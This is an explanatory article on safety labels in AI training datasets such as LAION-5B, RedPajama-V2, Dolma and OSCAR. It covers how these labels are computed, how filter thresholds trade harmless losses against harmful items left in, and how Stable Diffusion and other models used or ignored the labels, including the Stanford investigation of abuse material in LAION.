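# Why safety labels on AI training data often go unused

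## What are safety labels on training data, and how can a training run use them?

A safety label is a mark or score on a single item of training data, such as a web page or a picture, that indicates how likely the item is to be harmful. Harmful can mean pornographic, hateful, abusive or, in some recent work, useful to someone building a weapon. Many public datasets for training AI models include such labels. Filtering means removing the items labelled as harmful before training starts, and the items that remain are the dataset's safe subset. Developers often skip this step and train on everything, even when the dataset already includes labels. Whether they are right to do so depends on how good the labels are, what drawbacks filtering has, and what other protections the developer has.

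Developers train large AI models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and an image generator learns to produce pictures that match their captions. This produces a base model. A base language model will continue almost any passage, even a vile one, in the style of the web pages it trained on. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in post-training with much smaller and more carefully chosen data, for instance by rewarding helpful answers and penalising harmful ones. Chatbots learn to refuse some requests during post-training.

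Safety labels mostly concern pretraining data. Much of that data comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that releases a snapshot of around three billion pages roughly every month. No team could read even one snapshot, so software has to produce the labels.

### How software labels billions of items

The cheapest way to label data is with a blocklist, a list of words or web domains that mark an item as harmful. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such labels in RedPajama-V2, a collection of more than 100 billion web documents. One counts how many times a page matches a public list of obscene terms, and the other flags pages whose domain is on a public list of blocked sites. Weber and colleagues deleted nothing based on either label and left the filtering to whoever uses the data.

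A word list can identify dangerous documents only crudely, because a virology textbook and a plan for a biological weapon share much of their vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a language model, therefore used a blocklist only as a first filter. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, over 90% of the total, passed immediately. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, then examined the rest. In the last phase of pretraining, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so it cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation that training required.

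A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human-rated examples to score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. The developers of Dolma, an English text collection of three trillion tokens, trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on a public set of rated online comments. According to *Dolma* (2024), they ran both on individual sentences and removed any sentence that scored too high, so a page could lose one sentence and keep the rest.

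More recent pipelines use a large language model as the judge, at least for a sample. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a commercial model grade web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those grades. A second, mid-sized language model also graded the pages. The team gave each page the higher of its two scores because they preferred false positives (harmless items labelled harmful) to false negatives (harmful items the label misses).

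Cost largely determines which method developers use to label training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from simple name matching to a prompted version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that get flagged) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. The prompted model scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining collection, so they used a far smaller model that scored 0.94.

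Image classifiers usually work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that items with similar content get similar lists. OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, places pictures and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which approaches 1 as their directions converge.

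LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, first used CLIP to delete pairs whose caption did not fit the picture. They removed English pairs with a cosine below 0.28, and this kind of check removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. They then trained a small network to score pictures for sexual content, or NSFW ("not safe for work"), from their CLIP embeddings. Its training examples came largely from searches for pictures whose embeddings lay near those of chosen keywords. Once the embeddings exist, scoring even billions of pictures takes very little computation. They tagged pictures with high NSFW scores but did not delete them for it. They tried to filter out illegal material, but kept other potentially offensive pictures so that researchers could study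 them, and left users to decide whether to exclude them.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these labels are scores, so someone has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Even a count of obscene words needs a cutoff, whether that is one match or five. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more harmful items, but it also throws out more harmless ones.

LAION's label is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a picture is unsafe. In *LAION-5B*, the announcement released with the data, Beaumont (2022) counted pictures scoring above 0.5 as unsafe. These made up about 3% of the dataset, or roughly 175 million pairs. He added that other thresholds would give a different balance of precision and recall.

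A filter's threshold affects both how many harmless items it removes and how many harmful ones it misses. Let N be the number of items, p the share that is truly harmful, r the share of harmful items the filter catches, and f the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The filter then removes N(1 − p)f harmless items and leaves Np(1 − r) harmful ones in the data. For LAION-5B, N is 5.85 billion, and p is 3% if we treat the flagged share as the true share. Suppose a strict threshold gives r = 96% and f = 8%, close to what Schuhmann and colleagues measured for an earlier version of their classifier. Suppose a lenient one gives r = 80% and f = 0.5%, figures invented for illustration.

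| | Strict (low threshold) | Lenient (high threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pairs removed | 454 million | 28 million |
| Harmful pairs left in | 7 million | 35 million |
| All pairs removed | 622 million (10.6%) | 169 million (2.9%) |
| Harmful share of what is removed | 27% | 83% |

Under the strict setting, almost three quarters of the deleted pairs are harmless, although the filter wrongly flags only one harmless picture in twelve. This is because harmless pictures outnumber harmful ones by 32 to 1, so a low error rate on harmless pictures deletes more pairs than a high detection rate on harmful ones. Switching from the lenient to the strict setting removes 28 million more harmful pairs but also 426 million more harmless ones, about fifteen for each harmful pair. Both settings leave some harmful pairs in the dataset. LAION's own cut-off flagged 3% of the data, compared with 10.6%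 under the strict setting, so its filter was presumably closer to the lenient one.

Dolma's developers tried their two classifiers at two thresholds. At 0.4 the filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004 they removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The developers chose 0.4 because the stricter setting would have left them with less text than they wanted. The filters for quality, duplicates and harmful content added to this shortage because they removed mostly different passages.

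Thresholds from different classifiers are not comparable, either. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 for their weapons classifier after training models at several thresholds and comparing what each had lost, but that number can't be applied to LAION's or Dolma's scores. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that lowering the threshold can make filtering effective even with low-quality labels, if the developer accepts losing more harmless text and has enough computing power for pretraining.

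### What a developer can do with a label

The obvious use of safety labels is to remove the text they flag. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, Dolma's developers removed sentences, and token-level filtering removes single words and word fragments. To keep the training run the same length, developers must replace the removed text or repeat some of what remains. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger initial pool. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion.

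A developer can also keep a flagged item and sample it less often. Training runs already draw their data in chosen proportions. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for weighting whole domains such as web pages, books and code, and a developer could use safety scores to set weights in the same way. A page with a tenth of the normal weight is sampled a tenth as often. This reduces the harm done by flagging a safe page by mistake, but leaves some harmful material in the training data.

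Developers can also show the label to the model. In conditional training, the model trains on all the data, and each item comes with its label, often as a control token (a special symbol in front of the text). A user or developer can later request the kind of text they want. Maini and colleagues did something similar when they inserted a warning tag into harmful passages.

They also rewrote harmful pages. For example, a language model turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the postcard shows and why the lynching happened. The rewrite kept the historical facts. They used pages with the two worst grades to produce dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Rewriting keeps information that deletion would lose, but it requires paying for a language model to write the new text. In this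 project, the rewritten pages came to 100 billion tokens.

Finally, a developer can use labels simply to measure the data, without changing it. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card", which shows prospective users the dataset's safety scores and how often various kinds of harmful text occur in it. A developer can also combine these uses, as Maini and colleagues do when they use the same 0-to-5 grades for filtering, rewriting and reporting.

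### Four situations that look alike from outside

When a finished model produces something pornographic or hateful, it is tempting to conclude that its developer ignored the labels. There are other possibilities.

In some cases, there may have been no label to use. Raw Common Crawl text has no safety scores, and for some kinds of harm nobody had created any. Chen and colleagues found no labelled documents to test their weapons classifiers on, so they had language models write both the harmful and the harmless examples.

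Developers can also easily ignore labels that do exist. LAION published its safety scores both merged with the image addresses and captions and as separate files that users had to match to them. Anyone who downloaded only the addresses and captions could train a model without opening the scores.

A developer may instead have used the label only to measure the data, publishing the share of harmful items and then training on all of them. A hurried reader who sees percentages and categories in the documentation may assume that the developer removed those items.

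The last possibility is that the developer filtered the data but said little about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filtering NSFW content from the pretraining data, but the passage doesn't give the threshold or the share removed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of large AI developers, lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

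A model's behaviour doesn't show which of these happened. In the experiments in *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators produced unsafe pictures even when their training data contained none, apparently by combining elements of individually harmless pictures. A model that behaves well may still have been trained on unfiltered data, since post-training can teach it to refuse requests for material that was common in its pretraining data. Better evidence would be the training code, or a statement of which labelled items were included and at what threshold. When Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B, they encouraged developers to state which subsets and tagged images they had used, for example in a model's documentation.

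## What happened to the safety labels on public image datasets?

LAION announced its first large collection of captioned pictures, LAION-400M, in August 2021. Outside researchers searched it and found pornography, misogyny and demeaning stereotypes. Schuhmann and colleagues say such investigations led them to improve the labels in LAION-5B, its far larger successor. Every LAION-5B entry came with a score for sexual content and an estimated probability that the picture had a watermark.

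The team also ran a separate classifier for violence, hate and other disturbing subjects. Visitors to LAION's search page could switch that filter on or off, but the downloadable files include scores only for watermarks and sexual content. A developer who relied on those scores could filter out pornography but not violent or hateful images.

LAION gave mixed advice about the labels. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that the safety tags filtered out almost all the unsafe results on the search page, and that this should give confidence to anyone training an image generator. But in the same paper they warned against treating the remaining pictures as safe enough for a product. They also wrote in the dataset's documentation that it is "neither safe nor responsible" to put a model into production using the dataset as it stands.

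### Stable Diffusion 1 and the unused score

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that anyone can download and run. A team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser trained the first version in 2022, with support from the company Stability AI. During training, the software adds noise to a captioned picture and the model learns to estimate that noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a written prompt and remove noise until a picture appears. That picture depends heavily on the training pictures whose captions were similar to the prompt.

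Schuhmann and colleagues list the stages of training. The model trained for its first 237,000 steps (a step is one update on a batch of pictures) on LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion LAION-5B pairs with English captions. It then trained for 194,000 steps on high-resolution pictures and for the remaining 905,000 on pictures that a separate classifier had rated attractive. The version 1 model card, the document that describes the model to its users, defines the attractive subset by picture size, an aesthetic score above 5 and a watermark probability below 0.5. It gives no threshold for sexual content.

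The team used LAION's watermark scores to drop pictures but, as far as the card shows, did not use its sexual-content scores. Their use of the watermark scores rules out the innocent explanation that they had downloaded only the addresses and captions.

A shortage of data is not a convincing explanation either. In *LAION-AESTHETICS*, Schuhmann (2022) counted 600 million of 2.37 billion English pairs with an aesthetic score of 5 or more. For the later stages, the team therefore discarded three quarters of the English pairs because of how they looked. Dropping every picture with an unsafe score above 0.5 would have removed about 3%.

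Some evidence suggests that the later stages had more safety filtering than the card reports. LAION built an earlier aesthetic collection, LAION-Aesthetics V1, after dropping every picture with an unsafe score of 0.5 or more. Stable Diffusion 1 used V2, which Schuhmann describes only by aesthetic score. But LAION's index of its datasets describes V2 as the same collection with an updated aesthetic model, which could mean that V2 kept the safety filter. In the online discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, opened by mattmdjaga, a LAION member also believed that the high-resolution pictures had already been through an NSFW filter.

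Even if both of these are right, they concern only the later stages. In the first stage, the model trained on the complete English set. Schuhmann and colleagues counted 2.9% of that set as unsafe, or about 67 million pairs. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues also write in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the developers decided not to exclude the tagged pictures. Schramowski was in a good position to know about the labels, since he also co-wrote the LAION-5B paper.

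Schramowski and colleagues then looked for traces of this material in the model's output. They generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "japanese body". A nudity detector found exposed genitalia in over 75% of the pictures for Japan, compared with an average of 35% across all countries. The training data had the same skew. Of the 100 LAION pictures closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across all countries.

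These results show why a figure of 3% for the whole dataset can mislead. Sexual pictures were rare overall, but they dominated the training examples for some ordinary phrases. The experiment can't show how much a filter would have helped, because Schramowski and colleagues had no version of the model trained without the tagged pictures.

Other developers had responded to similar worries about their data by keeping their models private, offering them only through a controlled service, or filtering rigorously before release. Stable Diffusion's developers released their model with a safety checker that withholds finished pictures it classifies as NSFW. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website, lexica.art, that apparently generated NSFW pictures without restriction.

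### Version 2.0 and the strict threshold

Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch, this time using the sexual-content score, and released it in November 2022. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered the pictures with LAION's classifier at a threshold of 0.1, which it described as conservative, and kept those with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, presented the filter as a protection against child abuse. A model that can generate images of children and images of sex can combine the two, and anyone who downloads the model can switch off its safety checker. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, adding that the developer had to remove one or the other.

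Some users accused Stability AI of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned a fundraising campaign for models without restrictions. Other users noticed that prompts naming an artist, such as the game artist Greg Rutkowski, no longer produced pictures in that artist's style. They suspected that the company had removed artists' work from the data.

Mostaque denied this and blamed the new text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Version 1 used the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2.0 used one from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction that LAION had trained on its own data. If an artist's name is rare in an encoder's training data, the encoder can't give the generator a useful signal for that name, even when the artist's pictures are still in the generator's training data. Mostaque said that OpenAI's training data included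 many celebrities and artists and that LAION's did not.

Stability AI did blame the filter for making users work harder to get good pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it told users that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset".

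Neither the card nor the announcement gives the share of pictures removed, but LAION's figures allow a rough check. If people appear in 30% of the pictures (a figure invented for illustration), removing the 3% of the dataset that scored above 0.5 would cut the pictures of people by only a tenth, even if every picture removed contained a person. Halving them would require removing at least 15% of the dataset. So if the company's description is accurate, the filter probably removed many pictures that scored between 0.1 and 0.5, which LAION's classifier rated more likely safe than unsafe.

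### Version 2.1 and the lenient threshold

Stability AI responded to the complaints within weeks by releasing version 2.1 on 7 December 2022. It made this version by training the finished 2.0 model further. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model card in the company's catalogue, lists 55,000 further steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98.

A threshold of 0.1 keeps only pictures that the classifier rates at least 90% likely to be safe, so it removes a beach photograph that scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.98 removes only pictures rated more than 98% likely to be unsafe. The lenient setting therefore kept every picture scoring between 0.5 and 0.98, all of which LAION had counted as unsafe. It can't have removed more than about 3% of the original data, while the strict setting must have removed at least that much.

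| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP |
| Threshold for sexual content | None in the model card | 0.1 | 0.1, then 0.98 |
| Training | From scratch | From scratch | Continued from version 2.0 |

Comparing version 1 with version 2.0 can't isolate the effect of the filter, because the encoder and the data selection changed together. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 are easier to compare because they share an encoder. Stability AI reported that version 2.1 produced better anatomy, hands and pictures of people, which fits its claim that the strict filter had caused the earlier problems. But version 2.1 also trained for 210,000 more steps, and the evidence for the improvement is a company's announcement to unhappy customers, with no measurements. A proper test would continue training two copies of version 2.0 for the same number of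 steps, one at each filter threshold.

The lenient stage was short. Version 2.1 started from a model that had trained for 1.69 million steps, based on the counts in the version 2.0 card, so the 155,000 steps at 0.98 made up about 8% of the total. Tightening the filter is much harder than relaxing it, because once a model has trained on everything, the developer must either train a new one or try to remove what the old one has learned. Mostaque also said that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. A developer who is unsure about the right threshold therefore has a reason to start with the strict one.

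Readers of the 2.1 card could easily miss the change. Its opening paragraph gives both thresholds, but the training data section gives only 0.1 and still calls it conservative, so someone who read only that section would conclude that all of version 2.1 had used the strict filter. The training procedure section describes the version 2.0 checkpoint and gives no threshold. Stability AI had apparently copied both sections from the earlier card without updating them.

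The discrepancy matters for research on whether filtering works. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tests Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an example of a model retrained on filtered data, finds that it still produces nudity, and concludes that simple dataset filtering is insufficient. This is a poor test of strict filtering, because the last stage of the model's training allowed pictures that the classifier rated up to 98% likely to be unsafe.

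Version 2.0 provides a fairer test. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a nudity detector still found nudity in pictures the model generated from 4,703 prompts, which Schramowski and colleagues had collected from real users. The classifier may have missed some sexual pictures in the training data, or the model may have combined elements of swimwear photos and classical paintings to produce nudity. *No Safe Dose* found signs of such recombination. A strict filter may still make nudity rarer or less realistic.

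### Other models trained on LAION's pictures

Schuhmann and colleagues describe several other models that used LAION's data, but they report dropping tagged pairs for only one of them. This was LAIONIDE, a modified version of OpenAI's image generator GLIDE. OpenAI had removed people and hate symbols from the released model's training data, so the model couldn't draw people. Clay Mullis, a volunteer, set out to restore this ability by training it further on LAION's pictures.

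For the second version of LAIONIDE, trained on about 25 million image-caption pairs, the developers removed every pair whose metadata read "NSFW" or "LIKELY". They also removed captions containing some common slurs, but admitted their list was far from complete. LAIONIDE is a small case, but it shows that the labels took little effort to use. It also shows that filtering by the original developer has limits, since anyone with the model's weights and a public dataset can train the model on what the developer left out.

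LAION trained its own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M and on the English part of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues report the number of processors, the batch sizes and the training times, but mention no safety filter. These models match pictures with captions and don't generate images, so unfiltered data carries a different risk for them than for image generators. Keeping the flagged pictures may even be useful, because LAION built its sexual-content classifier on CLIP embeddings, and a CLIP model that had seen no pornography might be worse at recognising it. Schuhmann and colleagues don't give this reason, and their paper doesn't compare these models with a CLIP trained on filtered data.

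The brief descriptions of other projects, such as the image-captioning model BLIP, don't mention the labels either, though their developers may have filtered the data anyway. The published evidence suggests that few early users of LAION's data used the sexual-content score. Stability AI did, but it relaxed its filter within a few weeks.

### The Stanford investigation

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

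The researchers did this without viewing the pictures. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they relied mainly on Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of a picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. Thiel then used the embeddings to find pictures similar to the confirmed ones and also checked those.

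He also used LAION's sexual-content score to decide where to look first. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he said most of the abuse material he found had a score above 0.9. He criticised the developers of the first models for including all the pictures in that range even though the scores were available to them.

Because Thiel began with the highest-scoring pictures, he was bound to find more abuse material among them than elsewhere. A later check by LAION (2024) is less vulnerable to this problem because LAION compared exact fingerprints of the dataset's files, regardless of score, with lists of known abuse material from child protection organisations. The check found 2,236 matches, 522 of which weren't on Thiel's list. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99.

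If that is right, any of the thresholds discussed so far, even the lenient 0.98, would have removed most of the known abuse material. The developers didn't need to know which pictures were illegal, because the filter would have removed them along with legal pornography. This also somewhat supports Stability AI's claim that its relaxed filter still removed adult content, at least for the most explicit pictures.

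The score couldn't have caught every problem image, partly because LAION's classifier estimates whether a picture is sexual and has no category for the age of the person in it. LAION gives 0.95 as the lowest score among its matches, but 92 samples in its own log of the investigation are below that level, so a filter at 0.95 or higher would have missed some. Human Rights Watch separately reported 399 links that might expose private information about children without showing any abuse, and a score for sexual content doesn't help find ordinary photographs of that kind.

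Working with a child safety organisation would have been a better way to remove known abuse material than using the score. Thiel said that it would have let LAION remove all the known images while collecting the data. LAION instead used CLIP to look for pictures that matched a list of keywords. He thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse material in their datasets as early as 2021.

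Thiel and LAION disagreed about the true scale. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and his gut feeling was that the real total could be two to five times what he found. LAION calls its 2,236 matches an upper bound and says they refute claims of many thousands. That bound applies only to material already known to the organisations that supplied the lists. LAION's method also matched only exact copies of files, so it would have missed resized or recompressed versions of known pictures. However, LAION had fingerprints from early 2023, so its count includes pictures that had since gone offline.

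Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported a Stability AI spokesperson's response that the company had filtered LAION's data before training. That matches the card for version 2.0, but nothing in the record of version 1 supports it. Thiel criticized the early models, especially version 1.5. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safety measures. He estimated there were probably thousands of these models, many of which users had trained further to produce explicit pictures. At the time of the interview, he knew of no platform that had removed any.

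### Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, citing a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" in a statement to Fortune (2023). LAION (2023) also said it had developed "rigorous filters". In August 2024 it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. By then it had concluded that current filters alone can't reliably keep abuse material out of a dataset of this size. It recommended that anyone collecting pictures from the web use the fingerprint lists of child protection organisations.

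If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 matches from its public dataset of links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of links to suspected abuse material. Thiel had encountered the same problem and thought the datasets would need much larger changes.

LAION used its sexual-content score to make it harder to identify the suspected illegal links by comparing the old and new datasets. For the main release, Re-LAION-5B-research, it also removed pictures that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. This removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the dataset, so someone comparing the versions would find about 29,000 other links for every suspected one. People who still had the old dataset could use the same comparison to clean their copies without learning which links were illegal.

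The stricter release, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, also leaves out everything with a score above 0.45. LAION chose this threshold by looking at samples from earlier copies of the dataset, and judged that it removed most of the NSFW pictures. The filter removed 176 million pairs, or 3.0% of the original. That is close to the share above 0.5, so few pictures can score between 0.45 and 0.5.

LAION applies the 0.45 threshold to all datasets it derives from Re-LAION-5B, so developers who use these smaller datasets now get filtered data automatically. Users of the full dataset still choose between the filtered and unfiltered versions, and must give an affiliation and agree to use the data for research before downloading either one.

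When scores meant for removing pornography are public, people can also use them to collect it. In the online discussion about the high-resolution subset, mattmdjaga wrote that they needed legal NSFW pictures and found the unsafe score "quite useful".

### Filtering or blurring before release

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in selecting training data and its pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, more than twice the size of LAION-5B. The organisers ran classifiers over the pictures and captions and removed the pairs flagged as unsafe before publishing the pool, rather than leaving that choice to users. Their download tool also blurs faces unless the user turns this off.

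A developer who ignored LAION-5B's scores trained on pornography, but DataComp's pool comes already filtered, so every competitor who selected from it used the filter by default. Their use of the filter is weak evidence of how many would have chosen it. Researchers who want to study the removed pictures also can't get them from DataComp.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test object recognition. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team marked and blurred the faces to protect privacy, keeping the rest of each picture. Models trained on the blurred version lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Schuhmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hiding faces need not damage what a model learns.

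That result is about recognising objects, most of which aren't people. It doesn't show that an image generator could learn to draw faces from blurred ones. The ImageNet team offers the blurred photographs alongside the originals, so using the blurred ones is optional. Researchers who want to compare their results with older ones have a reason to use the originals.

For recent models, outsiders often can't tell which of these approaches a developer followed. Stability AI's 2022 card named the classifier and gave the threshold, so anyone with LAION's metadata could reproduce the filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions filtering too briefly for anyone to do the same.

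## What happened to the safety labels on public text datasets?

The text dataset most like LAION-5B is RedPajama-V2, which Weber and colleagues at the company Together AI and several universities published unfiltered, along with 46 kinds of score. Most describe the quality of the writing, such as how repetitive it is. Only two, a count of obscene terms and a flag for blocked domains, concern harmful content. Both focus on sexual material, as they acknowledge, so a developer who wants to remove racist abuse has no label designed for it.

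Most pages don't have even these two labels. Weber and colleagues sorted the pages by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They used a small model trained on Wikipedia, so pages resembling an encyclopedia got low scores. They published the labels only for the 32.8 billion pages with low or medium perplexity. The other 80.5 billion pages, 71% of the dataset, have no safety label unless the user computes one.

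To find out which scores are worth using, Weber and colleagues trained small language models on fourteen versions of the data, most cleaned with a different combination of filters, and compared the models on standard benchmarks. None of the filters they describe uses the blocked-domain flag. They may have used the count of obscene terms, which they credit to an older web dataset called C4, because they tested a set of "C4 rules". But they present the results without listing those rules or giving a cutoff for obscene terms.

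The benchmarks cover subjects such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, and none tests whether a model produces hateful or sexual text. The best filter removed near-duplicates and applied rules about text quality, which raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 37.6%. These results can help a developer choose which quality scores to use, but they don't show what effect the safety labels would have or where to set their thresholds.

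### A company that used both labels

At least one company did use the safety labels. eBay trained three language models from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and RedPajama-V2 supplied 59.6% of the training text (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2024, *LiLiuM*). The paper's appendix lists the 21 scores that eBay filtered on, including both safety labels, with their thresholds. eBay kept a page only if it contained fewer than five obscene terms and its domain was not on the blocklist.

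eBay says it chose the scores and thresholds to match RefinedWeb, a well-regarded English web dataset, as closely as possible. It doesn't present the filtering as a safety measure. RefinedWeb's developers had excluded pages from blocked domains, and the count of obscene terms came from C4. So eBay probably used the safety labels because they were already part of established methods for building good training data.

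The threshold for obscene terms is fairly loose and doesn't vary with page length, although the other rules admit pages of 50 to 100,000 words. A 60-word pornographic advertisement with four listed terms would pass, while a long novel with five would fail. The domain rule would catch some of these advertisements, but its scope is unclear. The blocklist's categories include gambling and blogs as well as pornography, and eBay's table doesn't show whether the company excluded all of them.

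Using the labels doesn't seem to have hurt the models. Herold and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on uncleaned and cleaned versions of English RedPajama-V2 text. Cleaning raised scores on three groups of benchmarks by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points. They had found that differences below one point could be chance, so the 0.2-point gain may not be a real improvement. They also applied all the cleaning steps together, including the removal of near-duplicates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety labels.

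Weber and colleagues name other models that used RedPajama data, including Snowflake's Arctic, Salesforce's XGen and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, but don't say how the models' developers filtered it. RedPajama is also the name of two datasets, and the first, RedPajama-V1, which imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, has no safety scores. OLMo's training data, Dolma, took scientific papers and forum posts from V1. Developers who used RedPajama data may therefore have received no safety labels with it.

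### OSCAR's adult label

Researchers led from the French institute Inria publish OSCAR, a multilingual collection of Common Crawl text, in successive releases. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) describes the labels added to OSCAR 22.01. One label, based on the UT1 blocklist, marks adult pages. Schools commonly use UT1 to control internet access, and its adult section had about 3.7 million entries.

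The dataset's creators kept the flagged pages in it. They argue that a label can cover more pages than a filter could, because nothing is deleted and users can refine the label later. This is a good argument for researchers who want to study web text or who disagree about what counts as adult content. But if a developer in a hurry doesn't filter the dataset, the pornography stays in.

The label also marks very few pages. In French, it flagged 32,870 of 52 million, or 0.06%. Abadji and colleagues suspected that it missed a lot of adult content, since an earlier study had found a larger share in a previous release. It also flagged some pages wrongly. Of 100 flagged French pages they checked, 23 were not pornographic.

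RedPajama-V2's blocked-domain flag and the domain filter that eBay applied also come from UT1, the list OSCAR uses, so they share these weaknesses. A pornographic site missing from UT1 can escape the domain label in each of these datasets, and combining several of them gives a developer no extra protection.

### Looking for what the label missed

In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) tried to find the harmful pages that OSCAR's label had missed. They began with classifiers trained on tweets that people had marked as hateful or bullying. These did well on other tweets but flagged about three quarters of the pages in one gigabyte of OSCAR, where the existing label marked only 23. They then retrained one classifier on OSCAR's own adult pages and on harmless text from the Pile, an English collection whose sources include Wikipedia and YouTube subtitles. It still flagged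 65% of the pages.

In their third attempt, Jansen and colleagues trained a model on 23,702 pages with OSCAR's adult label and flagged any page that it predicted well, meaning any page with low perplexity. Developers who filter by perplexity usually train a small model on clean text instead and discard pages that it predicts badly.

| Method | Training text | F1 score in testing | Share of OSCAR sample flagged |
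|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | Tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
| fastText classifier | Tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
| fastText classifier | OSCAR adult pages and the Pile | 91% | 65.4% |
| Low perplexity (threshold 13.51) | OSCAR adult pages | 99% | 1.01% |

All four methods had high F1 scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had little warning that the first three were useless on ordinary web pages. A test set made of tweets, or of pornography and encyclopedia articles, is much easier to classify than ordinary web pages.

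Jansen and colleagues preferred the perplexity method partly because its 1% rate seemed realistic and agreed with earlier studies. They report no manual check of the newly flagged pages. The method also may not have found most of the adult text. In one part of OSCAR that they had not used for training, the original label marked 31 of 119,280 pages. The perplexity method flagged 1,229 pages, including only four of those 31. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise only the kinds of adult pages that appeared in its training files.

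If most of the 1,229 pages are harmful, a developer who filtered this part of OSCAR with the published label would have removed about one harmful page in forty. The filtering would then make almost no difference to the trained model. Better labels need not take much computing time. The perplexity method took about 50 seconds per gigabyte, and Jansen and colleagues estimated that it would need 84 hours for OSCAR's five largest languages on their modest equipment.

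Their project is a documented use of OSCAR's adult label. They used the label to collect adult material, like the person who wanted pornographic pictures from LAION, but their purpose was to build a better detector.

### GlotCC removes some adult text and labels the rest

For *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) adapted OSCAR's software to collect web text in more than 1,000 languages. They also labelled pages from adult domains and left removal to users, mainly because OSCAR's check had found so many harmless pages on the blocklist.

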